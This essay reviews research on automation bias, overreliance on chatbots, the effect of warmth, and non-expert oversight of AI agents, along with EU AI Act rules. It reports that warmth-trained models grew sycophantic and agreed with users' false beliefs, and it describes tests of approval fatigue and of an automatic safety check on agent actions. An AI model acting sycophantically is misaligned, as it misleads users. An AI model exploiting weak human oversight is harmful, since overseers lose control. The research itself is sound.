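In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), eighty students did a simplified flying task that included watching gauges. Some had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended what to do. These students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, they missed it 41% of the time, while students without an aid missed only 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended the wrong action, they followed it 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

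Training doesn't prevent these errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave professional pilots a false warning of an engine fire in a flight simulator. When they explained their decisions afterwards, pilots often remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had not shown.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain such errors in terms of attention. An operator with several tasks pays less attention to whatever seems to be working without help. Since the automation is usually right, this rarely has bad consequences, so the operator learns to pay it even less attention. Some errors of commission happen because people never look at the contradicting evidence, and others because they look at it without taking it in.

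A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh fits this account. People monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks. They caught about 33% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it alternated between good and poor. They had little trouble catching failures when monitoring was their only task.

Nobody in these experiments had a relationship with the equipment, so people can stop checking without any rapport. Chatbot users can make both kinds of error too. Suppose the woman who talks to her assistant every day asks it to look for problems in her lease. If it overlooks the clause requiring six months' notice, she may miss the clause too, which would be an error of omission. If it wrongly tells her that she can leave early and she gives notice without reading the lease, she makes an error of commission.

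Checking is harder for her than it was for the students, who had reliable gauges in front of them, because she has to find the evidence and judge whether it is any good. But she doesn't have to fly a plane while she checks, and she can take as long as she likes. The finding about constant reliability is worrying for chatbots, because when a model makes fewer mistakes, users have less reason to stay alert for the remaining ones.

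### What makes people accept a chatbot's answer?

Chatbots usually support their answers with several sentences of detail. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared the probability a model assigned to its own answer with people's estimates of the chance that the answer was correct. People who read the model's ordinary explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. The model's probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people's estimates did, so its ordinary explanations left out useful information about when to doubt it. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express the model's confidence, people's estimates improved.

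Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether people accept such explanations. They gave 308 Americans difficult factual questions with replies from Theta, the fictitious model also used in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Half of the replies were wrong. Some included an explanation (details supporting the answer), and some included links to sources. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

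| Theta's reply | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71% of people who saw only an answer said they were likely to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% of those who also saw an explanation. The figures were similar when Theta was wrong.

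Some participants may have agreed with Theta's wrong answers because they already held the same mistaken beliefs. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong without help, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The differences between rows are better evidence than the high agreement itself, because the researchers varied the explanations and sources at random.

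Sources helped, although the researchers' tracking showed that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Another 45 clicked in all four tasks that offered them. Some of those who didn't click took the presence of links as a sign of credibility, so an assistant that always adds links could reassure many users who never open them.

People can also misjudge how well they do with a chatbot's help. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population that worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. People with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. A second study with 452 people gave similar results.

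Using ChatGPT was probably a good decision for these people, since it seems to have raised their scores. But someone who thinks she has 17 answers right when she has 13 will see less reason to check them. The experiment doesn't show whether she misjudged ChatGPT, her own ability to spot its mistakes, or both.

### When is an answer worth checking?

Nobody can check everything, and skipping a check can be sensible. Suppose that checking would reveal any mistake. It is then worth the trouble if

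chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of checking.

If the woman wrongly believes she can leave her flat early, she may have to pay £1,200 in extra rent. Reading the lease would take an hour, which she values at £30, so she should read it if the chance that she's wrong is above 2.5%. If the real chance is 10%, reading the lease saves her £120 in rent on average, but if she thinks it's 1%, she won't bother.

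Rapport could affect this decision in three ways. If she likes the assistant, checking may feel unfriendly, like asking a friend for proof, which makes her less willing to do it. If she trusts its competence, she will think every answer is less likely to contain a mistake. And if she believes she knows when it fails, she may accept that it makes plenty of mistakes but feel sure that it wouldn't make one about a lease. Of the three, this belief is the closest to "I know how it thinks", and someone can hold it without thinking especially highly of the assistant.

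### Does liking a chatbot reduce checking?

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each with the chatbot's answer already on the screen. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. For example, one question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat in India, but the chatbot sometimes chose the mosquito. For half of the participants, the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, while the others got the same information in a neutral tone. Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

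Warmth had no significant effect on checking, but the estimate is so imprecise that the warm chatbot could have cut the odds of opening an ordinary web page to a tenth or tripled them. One reason for the imprecision is that most participants opened ordinary web pages either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). The participants may also have been unusually careful, since many others dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension.

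Participants were more likely to agree with the warm chatbot than with the neutral one when it was wrong. The published model implies that a typical participant would accept about 35% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers and about 53% of the warm one's. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth subconsciously nudges people towards the chatbot's answer when their sources conflict. If so, a user could check as often as before and still rely on the chatbot too much.

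This result is weaker than it looks. Warmth increased agreement with right answers by almost as much, so there is little reason to think it affects agreement only with wrong ones, although the increase for right answers just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The effect across all answers was not significant either (p = 0.077). When the chatbot was wrong, people using the warm version did not get significantly fewer questions right than people using the neutral one, perhaps because some people who rejected the neutral chatbot's wrong answer chose a different wrong answer.

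A larger experiment by the same three researchers found no effect of warmth on decisions. In *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people in Britain read about a fictional city planning flood barriers and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover the project's risks. They decided again after talking to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. One version of the assistant praised participants' questions and used emojis, another explained its arguments with analogies from their jobs, studies or hobbies, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

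Among people who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the version. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. Warmth and personalisation had no detectable effect on these decisions, although participants noticed both. The plain version reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Either feature alone weakened this effect, but the version with both was about as persuasive as the plain one.

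The assistant clearly influenced people, but not because it was friendly. The experiment can't show whether participants relied on the assistant too much, because neither it nor the experts had the right answer. The experiment also gave participants nothing to check and no personal stake in the decision.

Flattery can even make people suspicious. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either praised them or stayed neutral, and either changed its position to match theirs or kept presenting both sides. On a 7-point scale, participants rated the flattering chatbot as less authentic when it agreed with them (3.55) than when it kept presenting both sides (4.03). They rated the neutral chatbot as more authentic when it agreed (4.09) than when it didn't (3.71). One man who talked to the flattering, agreeable version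 compared it to a "yes man". Another, whose neutral chatbot had agreed with him, attributed the agreement to the quality of his arguments.

Sun and Wang conclude that agreement reduces trust when it comes with flattery and increases trust when it comes in a neutral tone. Their analysis links the combination of agreement and tone to trust only indirectly, through authenticity, and they didn't measure checking. Still, the result suggests that an obviously flattering assistant may be less dangerous than one that agrees in a neutral tone.

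One null result is hard to interpret. Oleksa (2026), in *Trust Me, I’m a Chatbot*, a bachelor's thesis, had 108 people judge four moral dilemmas, read a chatbot's advice and then revise their judgments if they wished. The chatbot expressed care for some participants, presented the dilemma as a shared problem to others, and was neutral with the rest. The thesis measured how far people moved towards the advice:

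weight of advice = (revised judgment − first judgment) ÷ (advice − first judgment).

Someone who starts at 40, gets advice of 80 and moves to 50 has given the advice a weight of 10/40, or 0.25. The average weight did not differ significantly between the three groups. But participants' ratings of the chatbots didn't differ meaningfully either, so the caring version apparently did not seem any more caring. The thesis therefore provides little evidence about what happens when users do feel warmth. In an exploratory analysis, people who were unsure of their first judgment followed the warm chatbot more than the neutral one. That fits the idea that warmth matters most when people are unsure, but with about 36 people per group, it is only a lead for further research.

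Chen and colleagues likewise found no effect on reliance when a video presented chatbots as companions. Together, these experiments give little support to the idea that liking a chatbot makes people check less. But none lasted longer than a single session, and emojis from an unfamiliar chatbot don't create the kind of rapport that can develop over months of conversation.

People also don't always hand decisions over to an adviser they like. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) let 121 people choose between AI advisers with different views on everyday dilemmas. The most popular adviser reasoned from values the participant cared about but recommended the option those values did not favour. People chose none of the advisers 12% of the time when they would only consult one, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical,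 so people might be less cautious in practice.

### Does trust in competence reduce checking?

Trust predicted behaviour much better than warmth did. In *The Decision to Verify*, each standard deviation of extra trust in chatbots was associated with about 93% lower odds that a participant would open an ordinary web page. Participants who trusted chatbots more were also more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it."

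Participants rated their trust after answering the questions, so it is unclear whether trust reduced checking, checking reduced trust, or both. The statements they rated were about chatbots in general, but someone who had just caught this chatbot in three mistakes would probably trust all chatbots less.

The flood barrier experiment measured trust in the assistant's competence separately from emotional trust, which is roughly how comfortable people feel relying on it. Only trust in its competence was significantly associated with following its argument. This is weak evidence against liking as the explanation, because the two kinds of trust were strongly correlated (about 0.77) and the result was only just significant (p = 0.040). Participants rated their trust after deciding in this experiment too.

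Rapport can reduce checking through trust in competence only if it raises that trust. Kadambi and colleagues found that a warmer chatbot gained some trust, but far less than a more competent one. In the flood barrier experiment, warmth had no significant effect on either kind of trust. Rapport may therefore reduce checking in this way, but a run of good answers probably reduces it more.

### Does believing that you know when it fails reduce checking?

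After each question, Yazan and colleagues also asked participants how difficult they thought the question was for the chatbot, which is close to asking whether they expected it to fail. The ratings were among the best predictors of whether people accepted the chatbot's answer. People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were less likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Across all the questions, they did slightly worse than people who thought the questions were easy for it.

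That result doesn't prove that people can't tell when a chatbot will fail, because the researchers decided at random which of the chatbot's answers would be wrong. Knowing which kinds of question give chatbots trouble would not have helped a participant spot the errors. The ratings also came after the answers, so someone who had already found a contradicting web page might have called the question hard for that reason.

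Another finding from *Personalized to Persuade* fits this explanation better. People who rated their own AI literacy higher had less trust in the assistant's competence, yet they were more likely to follow its argument. People might behave this way if they thought AI often makes mistakes but expected to notice them. The researchers similarly suggest that these participants may have overrated their ability to judge the advice, but also that they may have followed it strategically. Neither explanation has been tested.

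In *The Decision to Verify*, however, people who scored higher on nearly the same questionnaire did better when the chatbot was wrong. They didn't check more often, so perhaps they made better use of what they found. People who felt knowledgeable about AI relied on it more in one experiment and showed better judgment in the other. Both experiments used self-ratings, which are a very poor measure of what people know.

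Trust in competence has the most support of the three explanations, though nearly all of the evidence is correlational. Users' belief that they know when a chatbot fails could be just as important, but testing this requires a chatbot that makes its natural mistakes and users who have had time to learn them. No experiment has linked rapport to this belief and, through it, to less checking.

### Warm models make more mistakes

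Rapport could increase overreliance even if users check as much as before. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to write more warmly. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to make them warmer without changing the facts. They trained each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

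According to the paper's summary, error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The average increase was smaller for questions with nothing added, but grew when the message also expressed sadness or a mistaken belief. In one example, a user writes that they feel down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
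|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a mistaken belief and emotion | 12.1 |

Messages that expressed closeness to the model did not significantly change the gap. So a warm model would not give affectionate users worse answers than it gives other users, but it might give sad users worse answers. The woman who tells her assistant about her bad days at work might get a better answer about her lease if she asks in a separate conversation.

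Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the increase in errors. Three of the models also went through the same training with cold, concise replies, and the change in their error rates ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on the knowledge test. A company that relied on those tests could therefore miss the problem. Instructing models to be warm, instead of training them to be, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

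The five models are now old, and large companies may train for warmth and accuracy together, which Ibrahim and colleagues think might avoid the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models without users, so their results don't show how many of the extra mistakes people would notice. But the result is consistent with the much higher sycophancy that Kirk and colleagues measured in their friendliest chatbot. Experiments that give warm and neutral chatbots the same answers leave out the danger that a warmer chatbot will make more mistakes.

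The effect on a user could be large. Suppose that a neutral assistant gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong, and that a user checks a random 20% of its answers and catches every mistake in those. She misses 8 mistakes. If a warmer version gets 17.4 answers wrong and she still checks 20%, she misses about 14. To get back to 8, she would have to check 54% of the answers.

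## What does this mean for oversight by people who are not experts?

When the woman who talks to her assistant every day misjudges it, she bears most of the consequences herself. But companies and governments rely on people to notice and correct an AI system's errors before those errors harm a job applicant, a defendant or a customer. Many of these people are non-expert overseers, who have no technical training in AI.

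### Who are the non-expert overseers?

| Overseer | What they must understand | Feedback when they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A user who approves an AI agent's actions | Which actions could do harm, and when the agent is likely to attempt them | Fast for a deleted file, perhaps none for a leaked password |
| An employee who supervises a system at work | Which cases the system handles badly | Mostly complaints, which cover only some of the errors |
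| A person who rates answers for training | Which answer is more accurate and useful | Perhaps another rater's disagreement, but no view of the effect on the model |
| A citizen or official who judges AI policy | How often such systems fail, and whether the checks on them work | Years late, and mixed with the effects of other decisions |

An AI agent is a model with tools that let it take actions such as running programs or sending messages. Some agents show the user a permission request before each step, and the user may have to decide based only on a line of computer code.

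Employees often get one-sided feedback. Suppose the woman's employer notices how much she uses her assistant and asks her to supervise a system that shortlists job applicants. If she lets a weak candidate through, the interview will show it. If the system rejects a strong candidate and she doesn't notice, she will probably never find out. After a year she may have a good idea of how often she lets weak candidates through, but no idea how often she misses strong ones.

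Raters, by contrast, have the answers in front of them, so they don't have to predict where the model will fail. They also tend to compare short exchanges, which leaves little time for rapport to develop. But if they prefer a charming wrong answer to a blunt right one, training will reward the charming one, and the mistake may reach everyone who uses the model.

### From rapport to weaker oversight

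The worry about rapport and oversight can be set out as an argument:

1. To oversee a system well, people must know where it fails.
2. Their confidence decides when they check.
3. Rapport raises their confidence without making it more accurate.
4. Therefore, rapport weakens oversight.

The first premise is true when there is too much to check. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and the user has time to examine 100. If she picks at random, she will find 2 harmful actions on average. Suppose also that 15 of the 20 are among 100 actions that involve passwords. If she knows that the agent is careless with passwords, she can examine those 100 and find 15. If she is wrongly sure that it is careful with them, she will pick from the other 900 and find about 0.6 on average, fewer than if she had picked at random from all 1,000.

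People don't need a theory of how an AI works to notice its obvious errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily found the defects that made the checks fail, but they often missed the others while feeling highly confident.

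Knowing where a system fails isn't enough either. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight also depends on whether errors are detectable and whether the overseer's interventions work. The woman could know exactly which applicants the system underrates and still be unable to help them if her employer won't let her change the shortlist.

The second premise is only partly right. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said that they checked less when they were in a hurry, the task didn't interest them or little was at stake. Confidence mattered too. One user checked the system's work at first but stopped after it did well: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another knew they were checking too little and called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness, so more accurate confidence would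 not have helped that person much.

In the experiment, people who missed the silent defects had often run generic checks that could not have revealed them, or had found evidence of a defect and misread it. Confidence may therefore affect when people feel they have checked enough more than whether they start checking.

The third premise is the weakest, since nobody appears to have shown it for chatbots. The argument is stronger if it relies on a long run of good results instead of rapport. The person who became "mindless" did not mention liking the system, and the pilots and students who showed automation bias had no relationship with their instruments. Rapport might add to the effect of past success, but it isn't needed to explain that effect.

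This changes who is at risk. A shortlisting system may have no conversational manner for the woman to grow fond of, but she can still get used to it being right. She may also carry over confidence from her own AI assistant, since people tend to think of different AI products as one thing.

### Do experienced users grow careless or more selective?

If past success makes people careless, long-term users should be worse overseers than new ones. The best usage data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval, and they could interrupt the agent while it worked.

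| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the figures as a change of strategy: new users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The technology news site The Decoder was more skeptical, writing that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

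The increase in interruptions could partly reflect a change in how users object. Someone who approves every action can object by refusing one, but once she switches on automatic approval, she can only object by interrupting. She could therefore interrupt more often while objecting no more than before. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input, a limitation acknowledged in the study. And interrupting isn't always a sign of vigilance. About 32% of interruptions gave the agent missing technical context or corrected it, while 17% happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

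The figures may also reflect who keeps using the product. People who had bad experiences with the agent may have left before their 750th session, so the remaining users could have been more trusting from the start. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the same people's early and late sessions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Like the earlier figures, this rate doesn't show how many harmful actions users missed, because even a perfect overseer would approve 99% of requests if only one in 100 deserved refusal. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to single commands. But users can also reject a good plan because they prefer another.

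A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who notices. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each person's session. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the planted command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of decline approval fatigue.

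The testers were compared with auto mode, in which a separate AI check reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Of the 116 it let through, the testers had refused only 6. On these figures, having a person review everything that passed the automatic check would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked on a project that wasn't theirs and had little to lose if it went wrong. Those who clicked fastest may also have reached 50 requests soonest, so part of the decline may reflect who they were rather than fatigue. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. A catch rate of 13.6% is so low that step-by-step approval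 would still look like a poor safeguard even after a large correction. Many users no longer have to approve each step, because Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans on August 14, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

Someone may lose concentration by the fiftieth request in a session but be fresh again the next morning. Over months of use, people can learn better ways to oversee an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly. Besides watching the agent and reviewing its work afterwards, they worked out the plan with it and set limits before it started, and those limits keep working when a developer's attention wanders.

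But the same developers had trouble reviewing code they had not written, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Relying on tests is sensible for errors they can detect, but it misses the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted, which passed the checks.

So experienced users probably become more selective, at least in programming, but the way they select can miss the most dangerous errors. Dhanorkar and colleagues studied heavy users, 12 of whom worked for the same large technology company, and expect people with less accurate ideas about agents to have more trouble. Programmers can also run the code to see whether it works, while the woman can't test whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job.

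### Does a supervisor need to know how the system works?

A driver can drive well without knowing how an engine works, as long as she knows how long the car takes to stop, how it handles on ice and what the warning lights mean. Similarly, someone who supervises an AI system could do the job well if she can predict where it fails, even if she thinks it looks up its answers in a database. This is probably the best reply to alarm about how little people know about chatbots.

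Verí points out that a person may manage an agent safely by following a familiar routine, even if they can't explain the agent's architecture, while someone who knows a lot about AI may still rely on it badly. In the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, people who had learned how the writing assistant worked did not catch more of its errors.

The objection is right that supervisors need predictive understanding more than mechanistic understanding. It doesn't follow that familiarity will provide it, because familiarity teaches people least about rare failures. Suppose an assistant makes a certain serious mistake once in every 1,000 uses. Someone who uses it once a day for eight months, or about 240 times, has a

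0.999²⁴⁰ ≈ 79%

chance of never encountering the mistake. Even if she checked all 240 answers and found nothing wrong, that would be weak evidence of safety. With an error rate of 1.25%, she would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no errors. A system with that error rate would get about 125 of 10,000 job applications wrong.

Drivers face rare dangers too, but they don't have to discover them alone. Instructors warn them about ice, road signs mark dangerous bends, and manufacturers recall cars with faulty brakes after other people's accidents. A car also behaves much the same from day to day, while a company can replace the model behind an assistant overnight. An error in a contract summary is also harder to notice than a skid because it looks like the rest of the summary, so the woman may have met the rare mistake several times without realizing it.

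Roughly knowing how the system works could help a little. If she knows that hidden instructions shape the replies and that the company can change them, she has a reason to start checking again after an update, even though everything has gone well so far. But she won't be able to predict from this which applicants the system will misjudge. For that she needs a record of its failures with many users, and her eight months with her own assistant can't replace that record.

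Employers can't easily tell who has the skills to supervise an agent, such as limiting its permissions, noticing when new evidence makes its plan obsolete, and asking for proof that it ran the checks it reports. Verí looked for a validated test that covers all the skills needed and found none, so an employer who picks whoever seems most at ease with chatbots is guessing.

### What does the EU AI Act require of overseers?

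The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed attempt to write such requirements into law. For high-risk systems, it divides the requirements between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Software that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, so the woman's employer would be a deployer.

Under Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. It must also enable the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

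- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of the possibility of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or to override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

This comes close to what the driver's defender wants. The overseer must know what the system can and can't do, which is mostly predictive understanding. The list doesn't require her to explain how a neural network produces its output.

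Article 26, as the European Commission publishes it, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. Authority matters as much as the rest, because an overseer can't correct the shortlist without permission to change it.

Article 4 covers AI systems in general. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this requirement. Since July 27, 2026, organisations only have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the regulation's preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. An employer could probably comply by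 offering a sensible course, even if it didn't help anyone catch errors.

The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. As of December 2026, neither article applies.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | February 2, 2025 (weaker version since July 27, 2026) |
| Articles 14 and 26, for high-risk uses such as recruitment | December 2, 2027 |
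| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

A high-risk system in use before the relevant date is exempt from these rules unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the provision mentioning automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. It is the only one the Act names. They doubt that the provision will achieve much, because the provider has to make awareness of the bias possible, but many of its causes lie with the deployer. A warning in the software won't give the woman time to read 200 applications if she has to check them all before lunch.

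The duty will also be hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer relied on a system too much, an authority would usually have to show that the system was wrong, and often nobody knows the right answer, such as who should have been on a shortlist. An overseer who is aware of automation bias can still approve the fiftieth request without reading it, and Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of requiring only awareness of it. They also suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias.

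Much of the oversight described above falls outside these articles. They don't cover the woman's private use of her assistant, and a programming agent is not high-risk merely because it can delete files.

### Should governments rely on human oversight at all?

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that laws like these rest on the untested assumption that people can do what the laws require. Of the 41 policies Green examined, 20 restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stressed that officials must use their own discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful".

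Green argues that all three fail for lack of evidence. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each one without thinking. Discretion helps only if officials know when to use it, and most research suggests that they don't. London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override software that estimates a defendant's risk, but many do so to detain people it recommended releasing. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

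"Meaningful" oversight usually includes understanding the algorithm. Green cites experiments in which explanations did not help people use an algorithm's predictions, and others in which explanations made people trust wrong predictions more. Overseeing an algorithm may also be harder than doing the task it took over, because overseers have to judge predictions that are, on average, better than their own.

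Green also objects that these policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score unless it changes some sentences. The court had doubts about the score's accuracy but was reassured by judges' discretion, even though that discretion did not make the score any more accurate.

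Overseers can also take the blame for other people's decisions. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green accepts that the investigators did poor work, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they introduced a system with known weaknesses in recognising Black faces.

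The evidence is more mixed than the conclusion suggests. Green mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and says it is unclear how much oversight could improve with better design. Most of the research also concerned risk scores and other predictions, whereas a chatbot's answer contains claims that an overseer can look up. But the newer studies of agents give little reason to expect good oversight from people who approve actions one after another.

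Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. Without that evidence, the agency could not rely on human oversight as a safeguard. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

This would give citizens part of the job, though most of them are not experts either, even if they use AI every day. But their task would be easier than that of the woman with her shortlist. They could ask the agency to plant 100 errors among real cases and report how many its supervisors caught, so they would not have to spot a wrong decision among thousands themselves.

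## What makes people's confidence match their understanding?

When people are too sure of what a chatbot will do, a remedy could make them less sure or help them predict it better. Other remedies try to change only their behaviour, for example by making them commit to an answer before they see the chatbot's. Researchers have often tested these remedies with household devices, credit decisions or simulated AI systems instead of chatbots, and with people who had no relationship with the system.

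### Asking people to explain

Rozenblit and Keil's procedure can also reduce overconfidence, because people who try to write out how something works notice gaps in their knowledge. In experiments by Meyers and colleagues, explaining a zipper also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood snow. Trying to explain a sewing machine might therefore be enough to make the woman doubt her understanding of her assistant, without anyone telling her she is wrong. But explaining doesn't account for the whole drop. In the team's second experiment, with 327 people, those who only copied out a description of a room lowered their ratings about half as much as those who explained a device.

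Doubt that spreads so easily may also be indiscriminate. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, had 69 students rate twelve devices and explain six of them. Students who wrote fewer causal steps lowered their ratings of those six devices more, as they should if they had noticed how little they knew. Ratings of the other six devices fell even further, but the quality of a student's explanations didn't predict by how much. (Students re-rated these devices last, after six attempts at explaining, which may be why the ratings fell so far.)

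Meyers and colleagues did not measure how long the lower ratings lasted, but expected the effect to be short-lived. In Wilson's second experiment, 133 students came back after seven to ten days. Their ratings of the devices they had explained had risen a little but were still clearly lower than at the start. They gave similarly low ratings to six new devices, such as a vacuum cleaner, which suggests that some general doubt remained. But no group rated the devices twice without explaining any, so some of the lasting drop may have occurred because people tend to give higher ratings the first time. The new devices may also be harder to understand.

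People who lower their ratings don't necessarily behave differently. In Elsayed and Verheyen's experiment, students who lowered their ratings of ChatGPT were no less willing to hand in its text as their own. People may instead change whom they listen to. Meyers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who had failed to explain an economic issue moved their opinions further towards a consensus of economists than towards the same consensus among the public. Failing to explain an unrelated topic, such as how a helicopter takes off, had a similar effect. Deferring to economists is sensible, but a user who feels ignorant might just as easily defer to the chatbot.

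### What is gained if only confidence falls?

Suppose the woman predicts that the assistant will answer each of 20 questions correctly. She is 80% sure each time, but it gets only 11 right (55%). Then a friend asks her to explain how the assistant works, she gets stuck, and her confidence in each prediction falls to 60%. Her overconfidence has shrunk from 25 percentage points to 5, but she still can't tell which 11 answers are right and which 9 are wrong.

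One way to score her forecasts is the penalty that developers use in pretraining, −log *p*, where *p* is now the probability she gave to what actually happened. Carlini (2023), in *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, used this penalty in a public game in which people forecast how well GPT-4 would do on various questions. One player of Carlini's game learned that they would have scored better with the same accuracy if they had been significantly less confident. The same is true of the woman. Her average penalty is

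at 80%: −(0.55 × log 0.8 + 0.45 × log 0.2) ≈ 0.85

at 60%: −(0.55 × log 0.6 + 0.45 × log 0.4) ≈ 0.69.

But someone who admitted to knowing nothing by answering "50%" to every question would also get about 0.69. She has improved from doing worse than that to matching it.

That is still useful if it changes what she checks. Suppose an uncaught mistake costs her £100 and checking an answer takes £30 worth of her time. If she puts the chance of a mistake at 20%, she expects to lose only £20 by not checking, so she checks nothing. At 40%, she expects to lose £40, so she checks everything. The last row of the table shows what she could do if she had also learned which questions suit the assistant. She would then know that it will probably do well on ten of the questions (it gets 8 right) and badly on the rest (it gets 3 right).

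| How sure she is that the answers are right | What she checks | Cost of checking | Cost of missed mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all 20 | Nothing | £0 | £900 | £900 |
| 60% for all 20 | All 20 | £600 | £0 | £600 |
| 80% for ten, 30% for the other ten | The second ten | £300 | £200 | £500 |

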